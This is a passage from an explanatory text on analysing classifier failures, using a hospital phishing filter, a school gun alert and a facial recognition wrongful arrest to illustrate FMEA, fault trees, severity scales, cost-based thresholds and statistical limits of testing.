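Analysts can also use the guide words to find failures of the hospital's filter that are easy to overlook. "Reverse" might lead an analyst to ask what would happen if a software update swapped the codes for the two labels. The mail server would then deliver the phishing messages and quarantine nearly everything else, even though the classifier had made no more mistakes than usual. Staff would notice the missing mail at once, but perhaps not the phishing. "Intermittent" might lead the analyst to consider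 a campaign of fifty phishing messages that differ only in the greeting, with some scoring just above the threshold and others just below it. A technician who finds some of them in quarantine might wrongly assume the filter has stopped them all.

The method is time-consuming, since six pieces of information, ten guide words and three kinds of road make 180 combinations for lane-centring alone. Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion" and recommend describing the system at a suitable level of detail and skipping guide words that repeat an earlier result. They acknowledge that several of their guide words overlap and that experience may reduce the list to little more than false positives and false negatives. A shorter list would save time but remove some of the prompts that distinguish the method from an ordinary list of wrong labels.

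### Starting from the harm

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event, such as an intruder using a stolen password to read patient records. The analyst writes down what would have to happen for it to occur, then repeats this for each of those conditions. Some events require several conditions together ("and"), while others require only one of several ("or").

Suppose the thief's message can reach an employee in three ways. The filter can miss it ($M$), a technician can release it from quarantine ($R$), or it can arrive by a route outside the filter ($O$), such as a private email account that someone opens at work. The employee must then type her password into the fake login page ($E$), and the second login step must fail to stop the thief ($S$), perhaps because she also gives him the code from her phone. With $\lor$ for "or" and $\land$ for "and", the intrusion $T$ is

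$$T = (M \lor R \lor O) \land E \land S.$$

The smallest combinations that lead to the intrusion, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are $\{M, E, S\}$, $\{R, E, S\}$ and $\{O, E, S\}$. A better filter would make only the first less likely, whereas a stronger second login step would make all three less likely. An ordinary FMEA does not show this because it considers failures one at a time. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* page, the main use of FMECA, which adds a criticality ranking to FMEA, is to check that no single component failure can be catastrophic.

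The analysis of wrong labels misses the technician's mistake. He reviews hundreds of quarantined messages a day, and when a nurse phones to say she is expecting one of them, he releases it, although it is really phishing. The filter had labelled the message correctly, so the worksheet has no line for it. An analyst is much more likely to find this failure by starting from the stolen records and asking how the message could have reached the nurse.

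However, top-down analysis finds only failures that lead to a harm someone has already listed. This fault tree would never lead to the quarantined recall notice, because quarantining that message doesn't help a thief. The hospital could draw another tree for a patient receiving a faulty medicine, but only if someone had thought of that harm and connected it with email.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, also starts from the harm, but the analyst studies control rather than combinations of failures. The analyst first identifies the losses to avoid and diagrams who or what controls what, then asks when each control action would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes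 of each unsafe action.

At the hospital, releasing a message is a control action, and it is unsafe when the message is phishing. The technician might release a phishing message because he sees only the sender's name and the subject line, or because he knows that many quarantined messages are harmless. He may also never learn which of the messages he released were phishing, so he cannot correct his judgement. This can all happen without any part of the system breaking. Showing him the full address behind each link and telling him about his mistakes could prevent some of them.

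Molloy and McDermid found STPA limited for cars whose driver and software share control, although they say analysts can extend its models to handle this. They prefer guide words for perception because a camera system mainly processes information and does not control anything directly.

The reasoning from the stopped lorry back to a run of eight missed images is also top-down. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a general method of this kind, which starts with a dangerous action of the whole car and derives the sequences of errors in a single module that could cause it. Attack trees apply a similar structure to deliberate attacks, with the attacker's goal at the top.

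### Searching the test results for clusters

A classifier's mistakes may reveal failure modes that nobody predicted. The usual approach is to collect the inputs it misclassified and look for groups of similar ones.

In *Fibres of Failure* (2018), Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified 99.05% of clean test images correctly. When they changed a quarter of the pixels at random in the 10,000 test images, accuracy fell to about 40%.

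Carlsson and colleagues used an algorithm called Mapper to find groups among the mistakes. Mapper first sorts the images into overlapping bands according to chosen measurements, which here included the probability that the network gave to the correct digit. Within each band, it groups images that produce similar activity inside the network. Because the bands overlap, an image can belong to more than one group, and Mapper links groups that share an image. Tightly linked regions with many errors are candidate failure modes. The researchers repeated the analysis on five different selections of the images and found 41 such regions in four of them and 37 in the fifth.

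They examined three groups of images of the digit 5. The network favoured 8 in all three, but in one group it still gave a fairly high probability to 5, while in the others it gave more to 2 and 3. They also trained simple classifiers to recognise members of each group and replace the network's answer with the group's true digit. This raised accuracy on newly corrupted images from 41% to 60%. However, the new images were corruptions of the same 10,000 digits used to form the groups, so the improvement might be smaller for other people's handwriting.

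The forty groups may represent fewer than forty failure modes in the sense used for the hospital's worksheet, because random noise caused all these errors and a filter that removed it might deal with most of them. The clusters show where to look, but a person still has to decide which of them share a remedy. More recent tools often use a language model to suggest what the members of a cluster have in common, such as "the only link is inside an image". These descriptions make clusters easier to understand, but someone should check them on new examples, since the model may choose a feature unrelated to the errors.

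The hospital would have trouble collecting enough mistakes, because the filter misses only ten phishing messages among the roughly 99,410 messages it delivers each day. Carlsson and colleagues ignored groups with fewer than 15 images. To find even 15 missed phishing messages by checking delivered mail at random, the hospital's staff would have to read about 150,000 messages. Employee reports take less work to collect, but they leave out the messages that fooled everyone. If the people labelling the test data also mistake a phishing message for a legitimate one, the filter's mistake will count as correct.

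This kind of search cannot find a failure that is absent from the data. Before criminals began to use QR codes, the test messages would have contained none, so there would have been no cluster to find. The search can also miss rare inputs. If one message in 10,000 has some feature that defeats the filter, a random sample of 5,000 messages has about a 61% chance of containing no such message. A larger sample reduces that chance, but it does not help with tricks that nobody has tried yet. To find those, the hospital needs someone to imagine them, which is the purpose of the worksheets and guide words.

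### Do different teams find the same failures?

Methods that rely on imagination may give different results when different people use them. In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two hospital teams separately analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Most of the failures the teams identified appeared on only one team's list.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), the same researchers checked two teams' analyses of these antibiotics by watching the process on the wards, showing the findings to other health professionals and looking at the hospitals' database of reported incidents. The teams had described the process accurately. But the other professionals thought of failures that the teams had missed, and the teams had left out omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem in the database. The teams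 would probably have included omitted doses if they had spent an hour reading the incident reports.

When two teams search for failures separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If its 15 failures are also 30% of all failures, the total is about 50. Together the teams have listed 29, so about 21 remain unknown. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Neither is quite true, since people with similar training tend to notice the same obvious failures, so the real number is probably higher.

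It makes sense to have two teams list failure modes separately and then combine their lists. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), two independent teams of pharmacists analysed how a Sri Lankan teaching hospital dispensed medicines. The length of a list is a poor guide to its quality. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports 378 potential failure modes in one hospital's unit and 184 in another's. The first unit may have been more complicated, or its team may have divided the same failures more finely.

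Finding failures is useful only if it leads to fewer of them, and researchers do not always check whether it does. *Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique*, a review of studies in hospital wards, describes a study whose researchers completed every step of the method but did not report its effect.

All these studies concern hospital procedures, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. Analysts can check for a suspected failure more easily in a classifier, by running thousands of test inputs through it. But they may find it harder to think of the possible failures, because neural networks often make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, unlike a nurse who forgets a dose.

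A language model can draft an FMEA in minutes. Users could test the draft the way Shebl and colleagues tested their teams, by comparing it with incidents the model has not seen. Agreement between two drafts from the same model is not good evidence that little is missing, because both drafts come from the same training and are likely to have the same gaps.

### Failures outside the scope

A competent team may also miss a failure because someone decided at the start that it was not their concern. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qualcomm, a chip company that supplies carmakers. A car has a feature that lets the driver take her hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. On a similar road near a motorway, the software misclassifies the road as the motorway and offers her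 the feature. She accepts, and the car steers out of its lane and hits another vehicle.

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate such an event by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. The ratings in this case put it in the "quality management" class, for which the standard requires no special safety measures. According to the worksheet, the event is also not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. If the situation had been rated one step more common, the event would have fallen into the lowest of the four safety levels.

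Abbaspour and colleagues then assessed the same event under ISO 21448, a standard for systems that cause harm without any part breaking. They gave it the same ratings for severity and controllability, but under this standard engineers must investigate further because neither rating was zero. They traced the event to a possible flaw in what the software had learned. An engineer who had stopped after the first analysis would not have looked for that flaw.

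In this illustrative example, Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is above the acceptable limit. The example shows that a classification can end an investigation too early, but not how often this happens in practice. They conclude that every AI component used for perception needs the second assessment, whatever its first rating. That would take a lot of work if each assessment were long. A short check of every component, with a full analysis of those that raise concerns, would avoid much of that work and would probably have been enough to find this hazard.

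The driver's responsibility is also a weak reason for excluding the event. She accepted the feature because the car offered it, and she may not have known exactly where it was safe to use. If the software's mistake makes the driver's mistake more likely, the analysis should include both.

The hospital could make the same kind of error by limiting the assessment to "the filter's handling of mail from outside". That would leave out a fraudulent message sent from a colleague's hijacked account, which may never pass through the filter, and the technician who releases a message from quarantine. VDA recommends considering users, surroundings and connections to other systems when setting the boundaries of an analysis. The hospital can still limit the assessment to the filter, but it should write down what it has excluded and name someone to examine it.

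## How severe a misclassification is

The hospital's filter makes the same error when it quarantines a conference advertisement as when it quarantines an urgent laboratory result, but only the second is likely to harm anyone. Severity measures the harm that follows an error, and that harm depends on what people and other machines do with the label.

### The school gun alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches security camera images for guns and alerts staff when it detects one, and it flagged Allen.

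Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline. Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety officials and a facilitator from the county police had reviewed it and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, safety staff call the police only if they confirm an alert. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for information. But at 7:17, Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local station because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23 looking for a suspicious person with a weapon, 17 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

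In WMAR's local television report *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen recalls about eight police cars, with officers pointing guns at him. He told The Baltimore Banner that they handcuffed and searched him and found only the crisp bag.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video, and the investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app and train staff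 and police regularly.

A company spokesperson said the lighting on the crisp bag had made it look like a gun, while the investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand. They found no racial bias, although Allen's grandfather still suspects it. Such bias would affect how often a classifier makes errors on different groups, but the severity of this error depended mainly on the principal's call at 7:17. Without that call, three people would have dealt with the same false positive in about two minutes.

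Most of the county's alerts probably ended that way. Staff had received thousands of them since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A later alert at Parkville High School, in the same county, did bring the police, but the outcome was milder. Students moved to a safe area while officers searched the school and found no threat, according to a Patch report in the AI Incident Database.

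The harm from a missed gun can be harder to work out. It is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the classifier had been right, which often nobody can know. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) describes a shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025, in which a student killed a girl, injured a boy and then killed himself. The detection system, Omnilert, missed his gun because of where he was in relation to the cameras. A correct alert would have helped only if somebody could have acted on it in time, so the deaths do not necessarily measure how severe the error was.

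### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Facial recognition software scores how alike faces are and reports the closest as possible matches. In the spring of 2025, police were looking for a woman who had used fake identity documents to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for matches to the photo on one of the documents using Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of pictures from the internet. The software returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived over 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

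West Fargo police gave the result to Fargo police at their request. The West Fargo department told MPR News (2026) that it did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. But a Fargo detective pursued the case against Lipps. The local prosecutor's office sought a warrant, according to FindLaw, and a judge signed it on 1 July.

The Fargo detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent in surveillance photos of the thief. The police chief at the time explained in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* that the photo on a fake document doesn't necessarily show the person using it. So even a correct match might have led the police to the wrong woman.

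Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was looking after a neighbour's children. Sottile reports in the CNN article *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that she spent over three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. A lawyer there obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed on 23 December to dismiss the charges, and she left jail the next day, more than five months after her arrest.

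The match may not account for all of that time. Court records indicate that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Her lawyers told CNN that North Dakota officials were emailed about her arrest on the day it happened.

Lipps has sued the city and the detective. She says she lost her home, car and belongings while in jail, and Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes her complaint that jailers denied her medicines and dentures. The city denies breaking the law and says its investigators did not rely on facial recognition alone. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city also acknowledges the police department had no written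 policy on the technology and gave no training in it.

Two police departments had the same facial recognition match. One charged nobody, and the other's investigation put a woman in jail, so the software's accuracy cannot explain the difference. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy issued after the case, treats a match only as a lead and forbids arrests based on a match alone. The rule will not make false matches rarer, but if officers follow it, a false match should usually waste some of their time without putting an innocent person in jail.

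### Severity scales

Assessors often rate harm on a scale with a few fixed levels. ISO 26262, the car safety standard, has four:

| Class | Injuries |
|---|---|
| S0 | None |
| S1 | Light or moderate |
| S2 | Severe or life-threatening, but survival is probable |
| S3 | Life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal |

The standard's guidance relates these classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment). An accident is classed as S3 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing an injury of grade 5 or 6, S2 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing one of grade 3 or above, and S1 if it has more than a 10% chance of causing any injury.

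If a car misclassifies a speed limit sign as a stop sign and brakes, the resulting collision might be S1 in slow traffic and S3 on a fast road. The engineers therefore have to rate the error together with the situation it happens in.

These classes cover only physical injury. Neither Allen nor Lipps was hurt in a way that would count, so both cases would be S0, although Allen's grandfather says the boy is now in therapy. Covering only physical injury is reasonable for a standard about car accidents, but a school or police force that used the scale would leave out most of the harm its classifiers do.

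Hospitals have scales of their own. The index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, which defines harm to include emotional and psychological damage, has nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure of that |
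| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

The same mistake by a classifier can fall into different severity categories, depending on what happens next. Suppose the hospital's filter quarantines the recall notice for a faulty medicine. If the pharmacist hears about the recall from a colleague and removes the medicine in time, the incident belongs in category B. If a patient takes the medicine and feels fine, it belongs in category C, and if the patient dies from the medicine, it belongs in category I.

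A risk assessment needs to grade what could happen, as the car industry's classes do, but the index grades what did happen. An assessor who copied "C" from last year's incident report into the worksheet would be assuming that the next patient will fare no worse.

Both scales rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another. People can agree that G is worse than E and still disagree about whether preventing one G is worth allowing ten Es.

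### The worst outcome or the average one

One failure can have many outcomes, so an assessor has to decide how to rate its severity. A common choice is to rate the worst credible outcome, meaning the worst that could realistically happen. Another is to average the severity of all the outcomes, weighted by their probability.

The hospital estimates that 97% of the phishing messages its filter misses do no damage and 3% lead to a loss of $5,000 each, an average of $150 per missed message. Of the legitimate messages in quarantine, 1% are urgent, and delaying one costs $500 in repeated tests and staff time. Delaying the rest costs almost nothing, so the average is $5 per message.

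The worst credible outcome of quarantining a legitimate message is much worse than a $5 cost. A patient could die because a doctor didn't see a laboratory result in time. Rating the worst outcome accounts for this possibility, and is safer when nobody knows the probabilities. However, an analyst with enough imagination can connect almost any failure to a death. If most lines of the worksheet have the highest severity, the ratings don't help anyone decide what to fix first.

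The word "credible" is meant to prevent this, but people set different thresholds for it. The car standard's 10% would be too high for the filter. Only 3% of missed phishing messages lead to a loss, so a 10% cut-off would exclude these losses, even though ten misses a day would cause about 110 of them a year.

Rating the worst outcome can also lead to a serious mistake if an analyst pairs that rating with the likelihood of the error instead of the likelihood of the outcome. The filter quarantines about 100 legitimate messages a day, of which one is urgent. Suppose one in 1,000 delayed urgent messages leads to a death. The filter would then cause about one death every 2.7 years. An analyst who wrote "death" in the severity column and "100 a day" in the likelihood column would be describing 36,500 deaths a year.

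Averages have a different weakness, which is that they are a good guide only to losses that an organisation can absorb many times over. Two failures might each happen ten times a day and cost $150 on average. The first always costs $150. The second usually costs nothing but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing $15 million. The hospital can pay for the first out of its ordinary budget, but the $15 million loss would happen about once every 27 years and might close the hospital.

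Nobody can calculate the average severity of a false facial recognition match from the known cases. The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen wrongful arrests that followed matches. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail, according to FindLaw, far less than Lipps. But a list of arrests leaves out every false match that a detective checked and discarded, so the average severity of all false matches must be lower than that of the arrests, and may be much lower.

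A practical solution is to give each failure mode at least two lines in the worksheet, one for the usual outcome and one for the worst credible outcome, each with its own likelihood. For a delayed laboratory result, the usual outcome might be a repeated test and the worst a patient's death.

### From costs to a threshold

If an organisation can express its harms as costs, it can calculate where to put the classifier's threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each decision for each true category. The costs need not be in money. They could be hours lost, for example, as long as every entry uses the same unit. With the hospital's averages, and no cost for a correct decision, the matrix is:

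| | Really phishing | Really legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 0 | $5 |
| Deliver | $150 | 0 |

For each message, the filter should make the decision with the lower expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the message is phishing, $C(\text{FP})$ the cost of a false positive and $C(\text{FN})$ the cost of a false negative. Quarantining the message costs something only if it is legitimate, so the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C(\text{FP})$. Delivering it costs something only if it is phishing, so the expected cost is $p\,C(\text{FN})$. Quarantining is at least as cheap when

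$$(1-p)\,C(\text{FP}) \le p\,C(\text{FN}).$$

Adding $p\,C(\text{FP})$ to both sides gives $C(\text{FP}) \le p\,\big(C(\text{FP}) + C(\text{FN})\big)$. The threshold is the value of $p$ at which the two sides are equal:

$$p^* = \frac{C(\text{FP})}{C(\text{FP}) + C(\text{FN})}.$$

For the hospital, this threshold is 5/155, or about 3%. The filter should therefore quarantine a message that has a 10% chance of being phishing, even though it is probably legitimate, because the expected cost is $15 for delivering it and $4.50 for quarantining it. Elkan's example is a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment although it is most likely genuine.

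The threshold depends only on the ratio between the severity of the two errors. It stays the same if both become ten times as severe, and it is 50% when they are equally severe.

The formula works only if $p$ is the actual probability that a message in the hospital's mail is phishing. Suppose the vendor built the filter on a collection in which half the messages were phishing, and the filter scores a message at 0.82. The odds of phishing in that collection are 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. But legitimate messages outnumber phishing by 199 to 1 in the hospital's mail, so the odds there are 199 times lower. The probability is then about 2.2%, and the filter should deliver the message. Elkan proves the general rule for this correction, which assumes that the collection and the hospital's mail differ only in their proportion of phishing, and that the messages within each category are alike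 in both.

The entries in the matrix also have to start from the same baseline. If the hospital recorded a missed phishing message as a loss of $150 and a caught one as a gain of $150, it would count the same money twice and nearly halve the threshold, to 1.6%. Elkan finds a related mistake in a well-known set of data on bank loans. The matrix there has a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. In this case the mistake doesn't affect which loans the bank should refuse, but it does make the total of the bank's results wrong.

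### When a delay can cost a life

So far the matrix has left out the risk that a patient dies. Suppose the hospital values a life at $10 million and keeps the estimate that one in 1,000 delayed urgent messages leads to a death. Each delayed urgent message then costs $500 plus an expected $10,000. Since 1% of the legitimate messages in quarantine are urgent, the average cost of a false positive rises from $5 to $105. The threshold becomes 105/255, or about 41%.

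The filter should now deliver a message with a 20% chance of being phishing, which it would have quarantined before. One rare outcome has changed the decision for every message with a 3% to 41% chance of being phishing, even though the classifier is the same.

This result depends heavily on a probability that the hospital can hardly measure. If the chance of a death were 1 in 10,000, a false positive would cost $15 and the threshold would be about 9%. The hospital should also look for rare disasters caused by false negatives. Phishing can stop the computers on a ward, and patients might die as a result. If one missed message in 100,000 led to a death, a false negative would cost $250 and the threshold would fall from 41% to about 30%. If an assessor includes deaths for only one type of error, that choice largely determines the threshold.

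A single threshold may not be the best response anyway. Elkan points out that costs can vary by input, as with card payments of different sizes. Suppose half the messages from the laboratory's address are urgent. Even without counting deaths, quarantining one by mistake costs $250 on average, so the threshold for those messages should be 62.5%. The filter could then keep a stricter threshold for everything else. But a thief who learned about the exception would try to make his messages look like they came from the laboratory.

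### Objections to a single scale of money

Many people object to putting a life and a stolen password on the same scale. They regard the two as incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. They also say that putting a price on a death misrepresents it, because losing a child, for example, is a different kind of harm from losing a large sum of money.

Economists reply that the $10 million is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not on what anyone would accept in order to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The hospital can't avoid the trade-off by refusing to name a price, because it still has to set a threshold. On the figures above, with deaths counted only for false positives, a threshold of 10% would minimise costs only if a life were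 worth about $1.2 million.

Every threshold implies a price, but it doesn't follow that the hospital should start from a price when choosing its threshold. It could instead start with a limit, such as no more than one expected death in 20 years, and then choose the cheapest threshold that meets it. Setting the limit also requires judging how much safety is worth, but doctors and patients can argue about it in terms of deaths, which they may find easier than arguing about dollars.

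Another objection is that a total doesn't show who is harmed. Blocking a phishing message protects the hospital's money, while blocking a laboratory result endangers a patient. In the Lipps case, the search may have saved the detectives some work, but Lipps went to jail. Elkan recommends measuring costs and benefits from the position of the "agent" who makes the decision. Someone who followed this literally could leave out everyone else, so an assessment of harm has to include losses to outsiders in full.

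Even then, a total counts a $5,000 loss the same whether it falls on a hospital or on someone with no savings. The assessor can give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people, or list each group's losses separately so that the total doesn't hide them. Compensation is another possible remedy. If a court awarded Lipps the $10 million she is asking for, the city would bear much more of the cost of the mistake. But the award would come only after she had spent months in jail, and many people who suffer smaller harms never sue.

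Adding up costs also lets many small harms outweigh one large one. At $5 each, two million wrongly quarantined messages cost as much as one life. It seems wrong to let someone die to spare two million people a slight nuisance, and this objection has some force. People do accept small risks of death for minor conveniences, such as when driving to a shop, but they usually choose those risks themselves, whereas a patient whose laboratory result is quarantined did not choose the filter's threshold.

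On the other hand, a rule that no number of small harms can ever outweigh a risk of death would be impossible to follow, because the hospital would have to spend every spare hour of staff time on removing a one in a billion chance of death. Some of the harms are also not small. The $5 is an average, and two million quarantined messages would include 20,000 urgent ones at $500 each, some of which may matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

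The hospital may not have to settle these arguments before it chooses a threshold. Suppose it counts deaths only for false positives. A message with a 2% chance of being phishing should then reach the inbox, and one with a 60% chance should go into quarantine, whether the hospital values a life at nothing or at $10 million. The disagreement affects only messages with a chance between about 3% and 41%. The hospital can count how many of those it receives, and if there are only a few each day, a technician could read them all promptly.

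## How often ordinary misclassification happens

A missed phishing message costs the hospital $150 on average, but that figure is of little use without an estimate of how many messages the filter will miss. For errors that nobody causes on purpose, the hospital can estimate that number from quantities it can count or measure.

### From messages to losses

Let $N$ be the number of inputs in a year, $\pi$ the share of them in the relevant category, $m$ the share of those that the classifier gets wrong, and $h$ the chance that such an error leads to harm. The expected number of harmful events in the year is

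$$N \times \pi \times m \times h.$$

The hospital receives 36.5 million messages a year, of which 0.5%, or 182,500, are phishing. The filter misses 2% of the phishing messages, or 3,650. Of those missed, 3% lead to a loss, so the hospital should expect about 110 losses a year. At $5,000 each, they cost about $550,000.

Each factor has to apply to the messages left after the previous one, so the 3% must be the share of missed messages that do damage. That may differ from the share for all phishing, because messages that get past the filter may look more convincing than average. If the hospital took its 3% from an exercise with crude simulated phishing, and staff fall for the real missed messages twice as often, there will be 220 losses instead of 110.

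Splitting a likelihood into parts can make it easier to measure. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) does this for a car that brakes automatically for objects on the road. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of obstacles multiplied by the chance of hitting one. The number of obstacles depends on the road, and the chance of hitting one depends mostly on the car, so engineers can study them separately. They can also reuse much of their analysis of the car for another road if the obstacles there are similar.

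The product is an average, and the number of events in a particular year may be quite different. On the earlier figures, delayed urgent messages cause about 0.37 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is $1 - e^{-0.37}$, or about 31%. Losses from phishing are probably not independent, because a single convincing campaign might fool twenty employees in a week. The yearly average could still be 110, but the number of losses would vary more from year to year than if they were independent.

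### What ten misses in 500 messages can show

Suppose the 2% miss rate comes from a test in which the filter missed ten of 500 phishing messages. With another 500 messages from the same source, it might have missed six or fifteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the hospital repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% or more of the intervals would contain the true miss rate.

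One standard method sets each end of the interval at a true miss rate that would make the test result surprising. If the true rate were 0.96%, a test on 500 messages would produce ten or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 3.65%, the test would produce ten or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 1% to 3.7%. That means roughly 1,750 to 6,700 missed messages a year and, if the 3% figure is right, about 50 to 200 losses.

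A larger test narrows the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many messages. If the filter missed 40 out of 2,000, the interval would be about 1.4% to 2.7%.

The 3% may be less certain than the miss rate. If it came from three losses among 100 missed messages that the hospital investigated, its interval would be 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if the filter missed exactly 3,650 messages, losses could range from 23 to 310. In that case the hospital would learn more by investigating another few hundred missed messages than by testing the filter again.

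These intervals also assume that each message is a separate trial. Phishing often arrives in campaigns of nearly identical messages, and the filter will probably classify them all the same way. Suppose the 500 messages came from 50 campaigns of ten, and the filter missed every message from one campaign and none from the others. The test then amounts to one miss in 50 trials, and the interval is about 0.05% to 10.6%. The miss rate is still 2%, but the hospital's estimate is much less precise than it would be with 500 separate trials.

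Finding the messages is also hard, since finding 500 phishing messages by random sampling would mean checking about a whole day's mail. Using only phishing that the filter caught or employees reported would make the miss rate look too low. A better shortcut is to check a large share of the delivered messages that scored just below the threshold and a small share of the rest, then weight the results to match the full stream of mail.

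Records of past operation can supplement a test if they are detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) give the example of a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned movement. Its log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

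It can also be hard to tell whether their monitor made the right decision. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been pointless, and someone has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. The hospital can identify false positives more easily because a technician can read the quarantined messages.

### When a test finds no misses

A test without a single miss doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the messages are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ messages is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

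$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 500 messages without a miss, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.6%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the filter has to catch about 3,000 phishing messages in a row. If it misses one, the test has to grow to about 4,750 messages to support the same claim.

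A filter that meets the hospital's requirement can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the rate the hospital allows, it still has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 3,000 messages. A longer test that allows a few misses would make the hospital less likely to reject a good filter.

Repeating the test causes the opposite problem. A filter whose true miss rate is exactly 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing, but a vendor who tests it 14 times, with new messages each time, has a better than even chance of at least one pass. If the vendor adjusts the filter after each failure and reuses the same 3,000 messages, a pass may show only that the filter has been fitted to those messages. The hospital should ask how many tests the vendor ran, as well as for the best result.

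### Failures that must almost never happen

By the 3/n rule, showing that failures are extremely rare takes an impractical amount of testing. Civil aircraft have had to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is not absurdly strict, because it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But showing that a system meets the limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

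Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and calculate the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of surviving a billion more.

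Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from a military-style command and control program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the testers had to run the program for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure to reach one level of reliability, and for 70 times to reach a level less than four times higher. A fix may also introduce a new fault, which is a particular concern for a classifier because retraining it on the messages it missed can change how it scores all the others.

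The hospital faces the same limit when it estimates deaths. It earlier estimated that one in 100,000 legitimate messages in quarantine leads to a death. To confirm from experience that the true rate is no higher, it would need about 300,000 such messages without a death. That would take eight years, and by then both the filter and the mail would have changed.

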